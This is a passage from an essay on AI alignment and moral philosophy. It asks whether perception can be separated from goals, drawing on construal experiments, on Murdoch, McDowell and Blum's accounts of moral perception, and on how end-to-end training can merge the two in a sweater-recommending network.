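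This is strong evidence that people's purposes affect what they attend to and remember, but weaker evidence about what would happen if only the goal changed, because each maze had a different start, goal and set of obstacles. The experiments also don't show how people find a good construal. The researchers' program compared every possible combination of obstacles, which the participants are very unlikely to have done. And an obstacle that someone ignored may still have looked as blue and solid to them as the others.

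If AI systems work similarly, the shop's test could give the wrong answer. An assistant that aims only for profit might never use the catalogue's information about fibre width. When the shop changes the assistant's goal to comfort, the assistant might start using that information and stop suggesting itchy sweaters. The shop would conclude that only the goal had been at fault, although the change had also improved the assistant's grasp of which sweaters itch. The goal would also have to be aligned before perception, which is the reverse of the claim that shared perception has to come first.

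However, Ho and colleagues' own model separates perception from goals. A construal can leave out causes and effects, but it uses the same utilities as the full situation. Someone who overlooks the sofa still wants to cross the room without walking into it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning (2025)* applies the idea to driving. An overtaking driver might attend to the car she is passing but miss another in the passing lane, and she could crash even though she wanted to avoid a crash as much as anyone.

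Goals can therefore influence perception and still be different from it. Hunger makes people notice restaurants, but being hungry isn't the same as seeing a restaurant. The maze experiments give a reason to doubt that perception and goals always fail independently, or that one always has to come first, but they don't change the definition of either.

### Seeing that someone needs a seat

Some moral philosophers make a stronger claim, that seeing a situation rightly is part of valuing rightly. Iris Murdoch's best-known example is a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law is good-hearted but unpolished, and that her son has married beneath him. The woman still behaves beautifully towards her daughter-in-law. Over time she looks again, more patiently and fairly, and comes to see her as refreshingly simple, not vulgar. Murdoch thinks the woman has done something morally important, even though her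 behaviour hasn't changed.

John McDowell and Lawrence Blum drew on Iris Murdoch's work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Iris Murdoch*. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell says that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of her, and calls this "a sort of perceptual capacity". Wojtanowska compares this with everyday cases such as offering a seat to an elderly person, and notes that on McDowell's account, seeing what the situation requires is enough for someone to act, without an added emotion.

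In Blum's example, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train while a woman with heavy shopping bags stands nearby. Both can see her, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. It would be odd to say that John weighed her discomfort against his own and decided to stay seated, because he was not aware of her discomfort. Jennifer Lyn Wright compares this kind of perception with the refined perception of people expert at a skill, and argues that it is central to mature moral agency.

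The standard reply follows David Hume, who held that desires, unlike beliefs, don't represent the world. On this view, someone can notice everything Joan notices and still not want to help. A pickpocket might spot the woman's discomfort before Joan does, because a tired person with both hands full is easier to rob.

McDowell's defenders can answer that the pickpocket doesn't see the situation quite as a kind person would. He sees that the woman is tired, but not that someone should therefore offer her a seat. McDowell adds that when a virtuous person sees such a requirement, it "silences" reasons against acting on it. At that moment, Joan's own comfort gives her no reason to stay seated, rather than a reason that the woman's comfort outweighs.

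*Virtuous Construal* defends this view as a psychologically plausible account of how virtuous people see things. Critics find it an unrealistic picture of human virtue. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* points out that if we reject the view and accept that a virtuous person can justifiably regret what she loses by doing the right thing, we have no principled reason to deny that she can also be tempted not to do it. The absence of temptation would then no longer distinguish virtue from self-control.

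This dispute matters for definitions mainly because the two sides use "see" differently. If seeing the woman's discomfort properly includes seeing it as a reason to help, nobody can see it properly without some of the right values. Joan and the pickpocket could still agree on how tired the woman was, how heavy her bags felt and how glad she would be to sit down. Zhong and colleagues' definition of perceptual alignment requires only this kind of agreement, so an AI system could meet it and still have the pickpocket's goals.

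Experiential alignment comes closer to what Murdoch and McDowell have in mind. Wanting an itch to stop is part of what itching is like, so an assistant that missed this would understand the experience incompletely. But the assistant can understand that the wearer wants the itch to stop without aiming to stop it.

John is harder to classify than the pickpocket. He might be a considerate man who was daydreaming, or he might not notice other people's discomfort because he doesn't care about it. Telling him the woman is tired would help show which. If he gets up at once, his goal was probably sound. But if he always has to be told, we might reasonably suspect that he would have looked if he cared more.

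### A network with one score

Hume thought action required both a belief and a desire, but McDowell thinks a kind person needs only one capacity. A developer might build something similar by accident. In end-to-end training, she adjusts all of a network's weights together, from the input to the final action, according to how well the action turns out. For example, she might train a network on customers' returns until it gives each sweater in the catalogue a single score, such as −4.

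The network may have learned that score without separately estimating how likely the sweater is to itch. If so, an 80% chance of losing 5 and a 40% chance of losing 10 both describe the −4, and neither is a more accurate description of what is inside the network. The rectangle is different because it has a definite length and width even if nobody has measured them.

If the wearer developed eczema and an itch became twice as bad for her, an assistant with a separate estimate of itchiness could double the penalty for an itch and recalculate its score for every sweater at once. The network with only one score per sweater would need new returns to learn from. It also couldn't help someone who wanted a scratchy sweater for a costume, because a low score might mean that a sweater was itchy, badly made or too expensive.

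End-to-end training doesn't have to produce a network like this. If the developer trained the network to serve customers who wanted different things, an estimate of itchiness would be useful for all of them, because the wool is the same whoever the customer is. A language model that can pick the softest sweater for one person and the scratchiest for another probably has something that works like a separate estimate, even if it is spread across many weights and nobody can locate it. Perception and goals can be separate in this sense without occupying separate parts of the network.

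In the network with one score, though, perception can't fail independently of the goal, and no fix can correct one without affecting the other. The developer can still ask separately how likely the sweater is to itch and how much the wearer would mind. But to correct only one of the network's estimates, she would first have to retrain it to predict itching separately from returns.
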